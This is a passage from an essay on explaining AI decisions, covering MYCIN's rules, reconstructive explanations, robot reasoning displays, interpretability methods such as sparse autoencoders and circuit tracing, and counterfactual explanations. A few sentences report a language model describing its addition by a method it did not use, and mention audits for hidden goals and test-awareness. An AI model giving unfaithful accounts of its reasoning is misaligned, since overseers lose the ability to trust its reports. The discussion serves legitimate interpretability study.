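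A justification also has no obvious place to stop. Explaining how tetracycline accumulates in bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey thought that people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches an idea they already understand, such as a drug having an undesirable effect on the body. But a false explanation can satisfy them too. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited this account, but it still helped students remember the association.

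The order of the rules' conditions also reflected an unstated strategy. Rule 535 uses alcoholism as evidence about the cause of bacterial meningitis. It lists the condition that the patient is over 17 before the condition that the patient is an alcoholic. The order makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked conditions in sequence, so putting age first kept it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. Whoever wrote the rule had assumed that children are not alcoholics, but the knowledge base did not contain that assumption, so MYCIN could not give it as the reason for the order.

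Some of the order in which MYCIN asked questions had no medical purpose. When several rules could settle the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which depended on when somebody had entered them. It sometimes asked one question before another only because the rule behind it had a lower number. A student watching the questions appear could not tell this arbitrary ordering from the deliberate kind.

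Clancey listed the goals in the order MYCIN settled them and found a plan that no rule stated. The program moved from general categories to specific ones, establishing first whether there was an infection, then what sort it was, and later whether it was bacterial and which bacteria the treatment should cover. The knowledge base did not contain these categories either, and it never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

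### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. Structural knowledge consists of the classifications and relations that organise the facts and rules of a field. Strategic knowledge is a plan for ordering goals and hypotheses. Support knowledge justifies a rule. The table applies these categories to his two main examples, with the strategy for tetracycline taken from Southwick.

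| Kind of knowledge | Steroids rule | Tetracycline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and the bacteria named in the rule are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis | The rule gives a reason for withholding a drug |
| Strategic | Consider factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses | Consider side effects before prescribing |
| Support | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection | Tetracycline discolours children's teeth |

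Structural knowledge can show what separate rules have in common. Another MYCIN rule treats a very low white blood cell count as evidence for the same three bacteria as the steroids rule. Both conditions go with a weakened immune system, which leaves the patient open to bacteria already in the body, but a list of rules doesn't show this connection. This explanation appeals to a more general idea instead of smaller parts. A mechanist might ask how steroids act on the immune system, but Clancey thought a learner first wants to know what role steroids play in the infection.

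He also described a program that supplied support knowledge for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a standard story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics are more susceptible to infection and can inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

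MYCIN did not reason through this story, which justified its rules but did not affect its advice. Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that the program would, but he found that physicians often cannot confirm the individual steps. They may work out how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it. Rules that lead efficiently to a diagnosis therefore differ from an account of why the diagnosis makes sense.

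Strategy was easier to build into the program's own reasoning. MYCIN could already use "meta-rules", which are rules about the order in which to try other rules. One meta-rule for pelvic abscesses put rules mentioning a particular family of bacteria ahead of rules mentioning another group. It did not include the reasons for this order, which were that the first family was the more likely cause and that physicians should consider common causes first.

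Clancey and Letsinger separated diagnostic strategy from medical facts in a new program, NEOMYCIN. Under one of its meta-rules, the program pursued any unusual causes of a hypothesis. When the hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program used the label "unusual causes" to look up the relevant bacteria and investigated them in turn. The same meta-rule could work for another disease with different causes under that label.

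NEOMYCIN could also display its strategy because it read it from explicit rules. In Southwick's example, a user asks why it matters whether a patient has recently been in hospital. The program replies that it is completing the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history. MYCIN would have cited a rule about a particular infection.

NEOMYCIN's explanations gained clarity without losing faithfulness, since changing the meta-rules would change the questions the program asked. However, untangling MYCIN's rules took many hours of work with the original authors, and some of the strategy remained hidden. The order of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules made the program consider alternatives at one level of a classification before moving down to the next. Clancey acknowledged that this was another implicit strategy. Someone could write it down as a rule too, but the program would then need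 a way to decide when to apply that rule.

### Justifications as design rationales

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, ten years after the 1983 article, Clancey (1993) still thought the division into three kinds of knowledge was useful, but he had changed his mind about support knowledge. He had originally seen it as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now called it a "design rationale", which should record what was wrong with an earlier version of the model, given how people had used it. People could give any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances changed.

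Clancey also reconsidered the label "What Mycin Knows", which he had once put on a printout of the rules. He wrote that a more accurate label would have described them as the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew. On this view, a rule's justification comes from the people who build and revise the program, and they may write it long after the rule comes into use.

The tetracycline rule shows how loosely a justification can be tied to a decision. The 1983 article gives the age limit as under eight, while Clancey's 1993 account and Southwick's review give it as under seven. A seven-year-old would be refused the drug under the first version but not the second, yet discoloured teeth would justify both equally well. That justification explains why there should be some age limit, but someone has to look at the number in a program's rule to find out why it refused the drug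 to a particular seven-year-old.

Another expert system, William Swartout's XPLAIN, tied justifications more closely to the program. According to Southwick, Swartout built a program generator that wrote the expert system from facts about a field and general principles, and recorded which of them had led to each part. The facts and principles given as justification had therefore helped produce the code. But as with the formula behind the lender's table, changing a principle would not affect the finished program until someone generated it again.

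Clancey also no longer thought that a program could be a "glass box" in itself, since its transparency depended on how its design fitted the practices of the people using it. If he could start again, he wrote, he would challenge medical students to find new cases on which MYCIN failed and explain why. That would be a demanding test of their understanding, because they would have to say where the program's rules stopped working as well as repeat them.

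### Explanations that depart from the program's reasoning

Clancey's early work added knowledge so that a program could explain its rules more fully. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, proposed dropping the assumption that an explanation must closely follow the program's reasoning. They thought existing explanations, which were little more than traces of detailed steps, suited the engineers who maintained a system better than its users. In their view, an effective explanation would often have to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add other information.

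Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes between the expert system's "line of reasoning" and the explainer's "line of explanation". The expert system solves the problem as usual, and a separate process then uses additional knowledge of the field to build a path from the data to the conclusion. If the reasoning is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute a different approach that is easier to follow.

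The trace of J. Smith's consultation runs backwards through two rules stated in negatives before reaching the one about bacteria. A reconstructed explanation could say more simply that Smith's defences were normal, so there was no special reason to suspect the bacteria that attack patients on steroids. It could also explain why steroids matter, which the rules did not, and leave out rules that, as Southwick notes, programmers included only for bookkeeping or efficiency.

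But the user can no longer assume that the program took the displayed steps. This conflicts with what Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, call fidelity, the requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. Wick compares reconstruction with what human experts do when they remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge. The comparison helps explain why reconstructed explanations can be so clear, but also why they may be inaccurate, since an expert who fills a gap from a textbook may describe a method they did not use.

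Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, report that Wick and Thompson's system, REX, allowed different degrees of connection between the explanation and the trace. Their own system, RIETO, did not use the trace at all. It could explain plans for shaping metal parts on a lathe whether a program or a person had made them.

For example, a user could ask why a cutting tool had an insert of size 15. RIETO would search its knowledge base and find a recommendation of a square insert of that size for cuts of that kind, though the planning program might never have used that recommendation. The user could then ask why the recommendation was valid and where it came from, and RIETO would name a textbook.

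Kühn and Birk asked whether this deceives the user. They accepted the objection for developers, who need to check what the program did, but argued that other users mainly need to know whether the plan is good. A planner may have to ignore relevant knowledge to finish at all, whereas an explainer that looks at one feature of the plan can use everything in the knowledge base. The explainer can even criticise the plan. If the applicable recommendations all favoured other values, RIETO reported that it could not justify the value in the plan.

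This is a reasonable defence when the user is free to reject the plan and can judge the arguments for it. But Kühn and Birk assumed, without testing this, that the explainer's arguments would favour better solutions than the planner's. RIETO's method of choosing an explanation also favoured the existing plan. When a user asked "why?", it set aside recommendations that conflicted with the plan as long as at least one supported it. Users had to ask a different question to see the arguments against the plan. Southwick held that a useful explanation should let people act on a conclusion or refute it, and he warned that some explanations make users happy without doing so.

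The defence works less well for the refused loan applicant, who cannot overrule the decision. If she was really refused because her income was mistyped, a reconstruction that cited her missed payment would lead her to fix the wrong problem before reapplying.

### Robots that display their reasoning

Most current AI systems learn from data and have no knowledge base like MYCIN's. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining*, a paper from a 2024 conference, argue that this is why they cannot explain themselves. In their view, researchers in explainable AI have avoided the problem by redefining "explanation". They generate rationales for a system's outputs afterwards, and these need not be the actual reasons for the outputs. (The same complaint would apply to RIETO, although its knowledge was all explicit.)

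Nirenburg and colleagues suggest that developers can use machine learning for abilities they think need no explanation, such as controlling a robot's movements, but should use explicit knowledge for reasoning and decisions that people must be able to trust. The group's language-endowed intelligent agents (LEIAs) follow this approach. They use language models only when a task needs no explanation or when errors would not make the agent unreliable.

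The paper illustrates this with a simulation in which a man named Danny has lost his keys in his apartment. He asks a team of two robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, to find them. The ground vehicle leads the team and talks to Danny. Panels on the screen display what the agents are doing:

- One panel shows how the vehicle interpreted Danny's request. The program translates his sentence into concepts from an ontology, an explicit catalogue of kinds of things and their properties, so that each term has a single meaning.
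- An agenda panel shows the plan and its preconditions. The vehicle needs to know what sort of object to find, what it looks like and where Danny last saw it. Danny has supplied only the first, so the vehicle asks him for the other two.
- Panels of "thoughts" give the agents' reasoning in English. The agents reason in the language of the ontology, and the program produces the English for people to read.
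- Another panel shows how the vehicle interprets what its sensors detect, using the same kind of concepts as for Danny's words.

The vehicle proposes searching the apartment, and the drone agrees. Each robot reports to the other after searching a zone. When the vehicle finds the keys, it stops searching and tells the drone and then Danny. It words the two reports differently, because the robots use compass directions while people generally prefer descriptions such as "behind the couch".

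The agenda panel, much like MYCIN's WHY, can show users why the program is asking a question. If Danny wonders why the vehicle asks where he last saw the keys, he can see on the panel that this information is a precondition of the search. If the panel shows the agenda the program is really following, this is the actual reason for the question rather than just a plausible one, and removing the precondition from the plan should stop the vehicle from asking.

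The panels leave out the parts that rely on machine learning. Nirenburg and colleagues say that they do not try to show what drives the robots' movements or how the robots search a space. The layer of the program that reasons with explicit knowledge has a list of the zones, but a separate layer controls how the robots move through them. So the panels could not show Danny why the vehicle took a particular route through the living room. The demonstration also omits how the agents choose their words, although Nirenburg and colleagues say that further panels could show this.

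They suggest that such panels could be an alternative to benchmarks for evaluating AI systems. But the paper reports no test with users, so it does not show whether people understand the panels, notice errors with their help or place more appropriate trust in the robots. Its evidence that people are reluctant to adopt unexplained systems is also indirect. It cites the many AI devices that US regulators had approved for radiology by 2021 and a remark that no radiologist had been replaced by March 2022. But radiologists might use a device without losing their jobs to it, and hospitals can decide not to buy one for reasons other than a lack of explanations.

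The broader claim that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable" is stronger than the argument supports. The objection to rationales produced after the fact does not rule out explanations that researchers find by examining and altering a network's internal parts.

### The part that nobody wrote down

An agent of this kind can use its knowledge base to explain only what somebody has put there. The robot's vision panel shows an interpretation of what the sensors detected, but not how the data-driven part of the program recognised the object. If the robot mistook a bottle opener for the keys, the display of its later steps could be entirely faithful to its reasoning, even though that reasoning started from a false belief. The display would help a developer locate the fault by showing that the error came before the planning, but it would not explain why the system identified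 the bottle opener as the keys.

Developers cannot always solve this by writing down more knowledge. They use machine learning to recognise objects largely because nobody has been able to state adequate rules for doing so. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that networks trained on such tasks have no short description, a readable knowledge base could not replace them without leaving out much of what makes them work. Even in MYCIN's narrower field, the experts often could not give the reasons for their own rules.

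Nirenburg and colleagues can reply that people do not need every part explained. They say it would be pointless to ask a robot exactly how it extends its arm. That is true for someone who only wants their lost keys, but if the arm injured somebody, an investigator would want to know exactly how and why it moved. So whether a part needs explaining can change after the developers have decided how to build it.

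LEIAs belong to a wider effort to build neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. In a common arrangement, a network converts an image into symbols and a program applies rules to them. Developers can check the rules, but training may give the symbols different meanings from the ones people assume.

In a hypothetical system, a network labels two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and an explicit rule then answers "different" if the labels differ and "same" if they match. The developers train the network only on whether the final answer is right. The network could learn to label every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, and the system would still answer every question correctly, because reversing both labels doesn't change whether they match. For a picture of a 0 followed by a 1, it would display "the first digit is 1, the second is 0, so they are different". The conclusion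 is right and the program did apply the rule, but both statements about the digits are false. Finding the error would require comparing the individual labels with the pictures, since the final answers would all be correct.

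## Explanations found by examining a neural network's internal workings

A neural network has no stored rules like MYCIN's that a program could translate into English. To explain an output by what happened inside the network, researchers first have to find parts of it that mean something. This is the task of mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) compares it to reverse engineering, in which a programmer who has only a program's machine code tries to work out what its variables stand for and what the program does with them.

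### Features as directions

After training, a network's weights are fixed, but its activations, the numbers its units pass on, depend on the input. For the refused loan applicant, who has an income of €30,000 and one missed payment, unit A's activation is 4 and unit B's is 39.

Researchers have found some units in image-recognition networks that respond to curves. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret.

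Even in the loan network, the applicant's score is spread over both units: A + B − 40 gives 3. So is the number of missed payments, since (A − B + 40) / 5 gives 1. On a graph with A on one axis and B on the other, every applicant is a point. The score rises as the point moves in the direction where A and B increase equally. The number of missed payments rises as it moves in the direction where A increases and B falls by the same amount. A large language model has thousands of activations at each step instead of two, and researchers usually look for features, meaning things people can recognise, as directions in the space of these activations.

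In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a feature must affect what the network does. The score meets this requirement, because raising A and B by half a point each brings their sum to 44 and gets the applicant her loan. The direction for missed payments does not. An observer can read the number of missed payments from the activations, but moving along that direction by raising A by 1 and lowering B by 1 leaves the sum at 43 and the decision unchanged.

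A network may also represent more features than it has units. For example, two units can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine. When one feature is active with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so treating negative readings as zero gives the right answer. When two features are active together with strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5, so the arrangement works best when few features are active at once.

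According to the superposition hypothesis, large networks store features in roughly this way. That would explain polysemantic units, because each unit would contribute to several features. But the hypothesis is unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues report that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own, and that networks do not represent everything as a single direction.

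### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns candidates from a large collection of recorded activations. Its first half, the encoder E, turns a list of activations h into a longer list z, which gives the strength of each candidate feature. Its second half, the decoder D, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct h. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

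‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstruction. Without it, the best solution would be to set every strength to zero. The second term is the sum of the strengths, none of which is negative. It pushes most of them to zero, so that the autoencoder has to reconstruct each list of activations from a few features. The number λ controls the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and using few features.

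Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but it would not guide training, because a slight change in a feature's strength usually leaves the count the same. The sum of the strengths changes smoothly but has two problems. An autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or switching any feature off. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Penalising the sum also makes strengths too low. If a lone feature should have strength 4 and λ is 1, the strength s that minimises (4 − s)² + s is 3.5. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and allowing only a fixed number of features to be active.

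Neither term measures whether a feature means anything to people. Researchers judge that afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly and giving it a label such as "Texas". They can also have one language model propose a label and another use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. If the predictions are poor, the label is probably wrong.

### Tracing a single output

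A mechanistic explanation also has to show how the parts are organised. In this field, a circuit is a set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that carry out a task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for finding the features and connections behind a single output of a language model.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The two main components of its layers are attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of units that process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to stand in for the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained to balance accuracy against the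 use of features, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs instead of reconstructing the activations it receives.

Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The prompts were limited to ones the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

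To study one prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors and hold the attention at the values it had in the original model. These steps guarantee that the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output. The strength of a connection is the activation of the source multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target. The same arithmetic works for the loan network:

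- Unit A receives 3 from the applicant's income and 1 from her missed payment, which makes 4.
- Unit B receives 3 from her income, −4 from her missed payment and 40 from the constant, which makes 39.
- The output unit receives 4 from A and 39 from B, which makes 43.

Even a short prompt to a language model can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by changing feature activations in the original model.

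### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The answer alone does not show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or had memorised a similar sentence.

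In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

The researchers tested this in the original model by forcing groups of features to negative values:

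- When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed. The model answered with other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.
- When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

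The last result is the most informative. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, there would be no reason for features from another prompt to produce the capital of California. The intermediate step must carry information about which state is involved, in a form that later parts of the model can use.

However, the tests are less strict than they look. Lindsey and colleagues' way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted changes in features, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually tried their interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Forcing features to negative values, rather than just switching them off, may also put the model in a state it would not normally enter.

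### Adding 36 and 59

In the second case, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly, but by an unexpected route. One pathway estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another pathway works on the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the pathways lead to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

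The features for particular pairs of digits are there for a mathematical reason. Imagine a single unit that detects sums of 5. It adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second and is active if the total T is positive. Then

T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too. The unit would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. To get from digits to sums, the model needs something in between, such as features for particular pairs.

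Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But when the features for the 9 in 59 were suppressed, it answered 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 to itself. The tests are stronger evidence that the two pathways are separate than they are for any exact account of how the digits combine.

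The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the publication year, 1995. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the model again had to add 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This partly fits the graph, which includes a feature for 6 plus 9. But the graph also includes an estimate that the sum is near 92, which the schoolbook method doesn't use. The graph for the longer conversation contained the same features as the original, so the model hadn't switched methods when asked to explain its answer.

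Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Like the reconstructed explanations that some expert systems gave, the model's reply is a valid justification for the answer 95 but does not describe how the model reached it.

Features involved in addition are unusually easy to check because the researchers could test all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues report that they made numerous mistakes when they labelled these features from ordinary text alone. For example, they thought the feature for 6 plus 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Researchers have no comparable list of cases for checking a feature involved in, say, refusing a harmful request.

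### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, by their own rough judgement, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and even in these they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Because the attention is fixed, the graphs show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Suppose a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again. Models can predict "Sally" by looking for the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that followed it. The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but leaves out how the model found that word.

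The transcoder's errors leave another gap in the explanation. They appear in the graph as nodes that affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a scrambled-spelling request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The graphs also show only active features, although a model may give an answer because some feature is inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote saying it can't answer. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. If this happens when the model doesn't know the answer, it may make one up, and the graph would not show the suppressed features.

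Finally, the replacement may respond differently from the original to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so an explanation of a long chain of steps is less reliable than an explanation of two neighbouring steps.

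### Compared with a list of what the model knows

The graph shows that the model produced the answer "Austin" on this occasion by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Without the graph, people could still say that the model has learned both facts and that the answer follows from them, but a model could have learned both and still answer from a memorised sentence. The graph also allows researchers to predict what will happen if they replace Texas with California.

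For the addition problem, a list of what the model knows could be misleading. It would include the schoolbook method, since the model can describe it, and that method gives 95. Without evidence from inside the model, an observer would have little reason to suspect that it got the answer another way.

The graphs also rely on descriptions of knowledge. Without labels such as "Texas", they would only show numbers affecting other numbers. Williams and colleagues draw on a philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that has the causal effects, and its content, which is what it represents. Researchers intervene on vehicles, here groups of directions among the model's activations. But they expect swapping two of these groups to produce "Sacramento" because one represents Texas and the other California.

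The list of facts sometimes explains an answer better than the graph does. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced "B" to a feature for tokens that follow the letter B, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. "It knows that the war ended in 1945" is a better explanation, even though it doesn't describe the mechanism.

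### Different features from the same network

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder with room for more features tends to learn more specific ones. One feature for the word "bank" may split into separate features for investment banks and river banks. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoders got larger. Splitting can also cause a general feature to miss cases it should cover. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words beginning with S may fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word responds instead.

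The researchers' settings determine which set of features they find in a network. This is a serious problem if the network has one true set. It is less serious on the pluralist view of Williams and colleagues, who hold that the best way to divide a network depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a model handles money may need a feature for investment banks, while someone studying its use of ambiguous words may need a broader one.

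Pluralism is a good answer to splitting, at least when the broad and narrow features are both accurate, but it helps less with differences that come from chance. Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. A researcher's purpose gives no reason to prefer one random starting point over another, so a feature that appears in only one run needs further evidence.

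### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Pluralism is harder to defend for the tiny "exclusive or" network, in which Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits and hundreds of interpretations of each. They looked for conflicting explanations that had the same purpose and level of detail. They counted two explanations as conflicting if they proposed different procedures or placed the same procedure in different parts of the network.

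When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of units in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for candidate procedures rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

Some of this variety may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues tested a circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether what remained gave the right answers. A network might contain several such circuits because it has redundant parts. Each circuit would then correctly describe what part of the network could do, but not how much that part contributes when the whole network is running. The matches for candidate procedures are harder to dismiss because they passed tests in which the researchers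 intervened on the whole network.

Real language models may have fewer rival explanations because they have to do many things at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on more tasks, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four tasks. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Those layers were only three units wide, so the result doesn't show what happens throughout a large network, but it also doesn't suggest that the problem disappears.

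A pluralist can still say that an explanation is good enough if it supports correct predictions and successful interventions. That is reasonable for the tests already carried out, but two explanations that place the same step in different units may lead to different predictions about what happens when someone damages or retrains one of those units. Anyone who needs to know what will happen must find a test that distinguishes between the explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards from the theory of causal abstraction, which require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

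In the Dallas case, the interventions are therefore good evidence for an intermediate step about the state, but weaker evidence that the features in the graph are the only correct way to describe that step.

### Is there a short mechanism to find?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott raised a more general objection in 2025. They doubt that the behaviour of complex systems reduces to short mechanisms that people could understand. Lillicrap and Kording had a similar worry.

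Anthropic's own results give some support to the objection. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even behind responses to fairly simple prompts. They think a faithful description of the mechanisms would need an overwhelmingly large graph, and that their short accounts always leave something out. The two-step story about Dallas is short partly because the researchers removed most of the graph and grouped the rest.

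Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism because looking for mechanisms doesn't require treating the smallest parts as the most important. A feature spread over thousands of units can be part of a mechanism, just as a heart can. This answers the claim that the field must explain everything from the bottom up, but researchers still have to show, for each behaviour, that a short and accurate description exists at some higher level. They have made a reasonable case for this in one step of the Dallas example, but not for the model as a whole.

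Another response is to look for simple laws that apply to networks in general. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that the main obstacle is complexity, since researchers can already measure every weight and activation. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict broad statistics, such as how performance changes with a network's size, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Such laws could explain why larger networks tend to make fewer errors, but someone who wants to know why a particular model said "Austin" would still need to examine that model.

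### Full understanding or useful tools

By November 2026 these methods were still far from explaining most of what a leading model does. Barez and colleagues repeat a judgement from the previous year that the tools fall far short of the coverage and reliability needed for a comprehensive understanding. Most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time, while a model working on a long task may produce thousands. Few researchers have used cross-layer transcoders since 2025, probably because they are hard to train for large models. Their number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of layers they cover.

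Barez and colleagues describe a disagreement over the goal of interpretability research. Supporters of "ambitious" interpretability want a complete account of how a model works, because a partial one could miss a hidden fault. They accept loose standards for now and plan to tighten them as methods improve. Supporters of "pragmatic" interpretability look for tools that help with a particular problem, whether or not they explain the whole mechanism. In one exercise, several teams audited a model to find its hidden goal, as practice for finding such goals in future models. Anthropic has also used pragmatic methods to control whether a model behaves as though it is being tested.

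Pragmatic work can succeed without a full explanation. For example, researchers have found a direction in models' activations that they can use to make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this direction may be only part of how the model represents refusal. Conversely, researchers may know where a mechanism is and still be unable to control it.

The difference matters most when people want to show that something is absent. An auditor who finds features for a hidden goal, and changes the model's behaviour by suppressing them, has learned something important even if most of the model remains unexplained, but finding nothing would have taught the auditor much less. Lindsey and colleagues say that if they used their method and found no problems, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because they could easily have missed some.

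Looking inside a model doesn't always help predict its behavior either. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, who gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how the model would behave in different circumstances. These agents did no better than agents that had only read transcripts of the model's outputs.

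## Explanations based only on inputs and outputs

Karvonen and colleagues' result suggests that people may be able to learn a lot about a system without looking inside it. Anyone who can run a program can try this, including outsiders who aren't allowed to see the code.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations use counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a system gave its output because certain variables had certain values, and that the output would have been different in a specified way if those variables had had other specified values and everything else had stayed the same. For example, a lender could tell a refused applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned €35,000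 instead of €30,000, or if she had not missed a payment.

Ideally, the alternative values are as close as possible to the real ones. Wachter and colleagues thought such explanations could help people understand a decision, challenge it or get a better one next time, without learning how the system works.

Write a for the real application, a′ for an altered one, f(a′) for the system's output on the altered one and y′ for the output the applicant wants. Finding the closest counterfactual then means solving

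min over a′, max over λ:  λ(f(a′) − y′)² + d(a, a′)

The first term is the squared gap between the output and the target, and the second is the distance between the two applications. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises missing the target. In practice, researchers raise λ until the output is close enough.

For the lender, f is the score and y′ is 4. Suppose the search can change only the applicant's income and measures distance in units of €10,000. With λ = 1, the best altered income is €33,750, which scores 3.75, because falling slightly short of 4 allows a smaller change. With λ = 10, it is €34,875, which scores 3.975. As λ grows, the best income approaches €35,000.

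Computing an explanation may require access to the inside of the system, even if the person who receives it doesn't need that access. Wachter and colleagues used a standard optimiser that follows the slope of a network's output, which it calculates from the weights. Someone without access to the weights would have to estimate the slope by trying many similar applications.

### Which change is smallest?

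Whether an income of €35,000 or no missed payment is the closer alternative depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the distance is the change in income plus the change in missed payments. With income in units of €10,000, the extra €5,000 counts as 0.5 and the missed payment as 1, so the explanation is the income. With income in euros, the extra €5,000 counts as 5,000, so it is the missed payment.

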